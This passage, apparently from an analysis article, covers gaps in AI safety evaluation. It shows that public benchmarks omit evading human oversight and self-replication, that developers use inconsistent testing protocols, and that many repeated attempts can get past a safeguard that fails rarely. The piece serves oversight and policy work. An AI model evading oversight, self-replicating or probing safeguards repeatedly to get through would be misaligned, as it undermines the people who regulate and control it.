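Regulators face the same shortage of suitable tests. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities listed in a taxonomy for the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No public benchmark in the analysis covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A regulator who relied on public scores would have no direct evidence about the ability that Anthropic's threshold covers.

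Ulurmak and Kurban cite the AI Act and guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, as a reason to produce evaluations that regulators can interpret. They found no single safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models. Companies use different graders, assume different kinds of attacker, and allow different numbers of attempts. The number of attempts alone can reverse a verdict. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time will usually seem sound to a tester who tries once, but someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

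Evaluation in the United States has depended heavily on AI companies. KSL reports that most details about the technology and its risks have come from them, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety. METR could examine Anthropic's progress because Anthropic invited it to.
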